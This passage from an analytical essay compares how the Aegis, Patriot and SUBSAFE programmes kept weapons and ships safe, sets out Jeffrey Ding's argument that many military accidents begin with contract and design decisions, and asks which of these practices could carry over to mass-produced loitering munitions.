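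Months before a deployment, officers and senior sailors begin studying the mission and the region and drafting the doctrine, which the captain approves. When the ship arrives, the crew switch the doctrine on with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything in the area would make the ship fire in peacetime. A key-operated switch keeps any voltage from reaching the missiles. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorised in writing, can activate the doctrine for live use.

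In a simulated attack, Galluch's sailors took less than a minute to fire a missile manually. Firing in Auto-Special mode took only a few seconds, but the sailors turned the key on just before the launch and off again straight afterwards. Scharre realised that they didn't trust the automation and that they weren't supposed to trust it.

Patriot crews in 2003 had only a few modes, whose rules engineers had written years earlier. Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command of a ship, whereas the officer who decided to fire on the British Tornado was a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews also get constant feedback because they use the system every day at sea. Patriot crews trained in what Hawley called a "sham environment", and their commanders had little reason to make the training harder, because the Army judged them by how many trained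 crews they had ready.

Scharre's *Army of None* reported that Aegis ships had gone nearly 30 years without another accident like the Vincennes shootdown. That record ended in 2024, when USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. The 2024 shootdown is consistent with Scharre's assessment, which limited its praise to peacetime. He expected war to be harder because crews can't practise in real combat and an enemy looks for weaknesses to exploit.

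He also argued that a fully autonomous weapon loses what makes these organisations reliable, since no people are present when it attacks. This is a strong objection to relying on people to react, as a carrier's crew does, but a weaker one to SUBSAFE's inspections or to testing doctrine with the weapons disabled, because people do that work beforehand.

### Faults that began with the contract

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both theories begin their explanations of accidents too late. In his view, many military accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what the software should do. In the traditional "waterfall" method, they write the requirements, then design, build and test the software in order. The people who will use it have little say until the end, when major changes are too expensive.

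One example in *Machine Failing* is a Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the battery's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave the fix low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

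Ding then examines four cases in detail:

- **USS Vincennes, 1988.** In the mid-1970s an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He ended up screaming at his boss about it, but the display went without. Sailors had to compare altitudes in their heads during combat, and the Vincennes crew got it wrong. The official investigation ran to 153 pages and never mentioned RCA.
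- **Patriot, 2003.** The contractor, Raytheon, used the waterfall method, which Ding blames for the late testing with users that Hawley had criticised.
- **USS John S. McCain, 2017.** The destroyer hit a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls made it easy to lose track of which station was steering. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment, and a later survey found that sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.
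- **The Kabul airlift, 2021.** An Air Force software unit called Kessel Run had developed its flight-planning program in short cycles with its users. When the evacuation of more than 120,000 people overloaded the program, the unit fixed it within 12 hours.

The three accidents are good evidence that bad design decisions can leave even a well-trained crew struggling, but weaker evidence that the waterfall method is more dangerous than the alternative. Waterfall was the usual way to develop military software, so most accidents and most successes would involve software developed this way. Aegis came out of a waterfall process, and Scharre presents it as a model of safe operation. The only case of the newer method is a success with a planning tool, not a weapon. Ding acknowledges that one mission proves little, and that constant updates may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

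### What carries over to cheap drones

The US Navy has about 70 submarines, each of which serves for decades, whereas an army at war may buy tens of thousands of single-use loitering munitions and update their software every few weeks.

SUBSAFE's narrow scope would suit these weapons well. An army could certify only the fuze, the limits on area and time, and the abort command. These change much less often than the target-recognition software, so engineers could update that software every fortnight without certifying everything again, as long as it can't alter the certified parts. But certifying the fuze would not stop a munition from attacking a combine harvester, just as SUBSAFE did not prevent the Greeneville collision.

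Requiring documented proof for every part takes less work than it sounds. At 15 minutes per munition, checking the records for 10,000 munitions would take 2,500 hours, less than two years' work for one inspector. For a million munitions, the army would need about 150 inspectors for a year. It would be harder to get honest records from small workshops that switch to whatever components they can buy. Software is easier, because one set of evidence covers every identical copy.

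A separate technical authority costs little, but its decisions would be hard to enforce in a war. After losing Thresher in 1963, the Navy could restrict its whole fleet until it understood the problem. An army under attack may have no replacement for a grounded drone, and a commander will be tempted to overrule the engineer who grounded it. The Navy's approach is still useful because it limited how deep submarines could dive instead of keeping them all in port. An army could similarly allow a suspect munition only over areas without civilians or friendly troops.

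The Aegis practice of testing doctrine with the weapons disabled is probably the most useful to copy. Soldiers could fly a few munitions without warheads over the area and record everything the software would have attacked. They would then find out before anyone got hurt if it had targeted a harvester. After an update, they could run the recorded video through the new software without flying again. The test would miss anything the enemy did differently the next day, such as jamming or using new decoys.

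Long experience is hard to reproduce with drones, because an army that is expanding fast can't give each operator anything like Galluch's 18 years. Submarine designers and senior managers routinely go along on sea trials, so they have a strong personal interest in sound welds. Drone designers don't share that kind of risk, because nobody rides in a drone and the people it hits by mistake may live in another country.

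In a 2018 talk, Scharre said that people had time to make moral choices about autonomous weapons mainly because the United States buys weapons slowly. Mass production in a war leaves much less time for those choices. It also makes Ding's remedy easier, because soldiers can tell programmers what went wrong and get a new version within days. But soldiers will mostly report the tanks their drones missed. The farmer whose harvester a drone nearly hit has no way to report it, so the army would have to assign someone to look for such cases.
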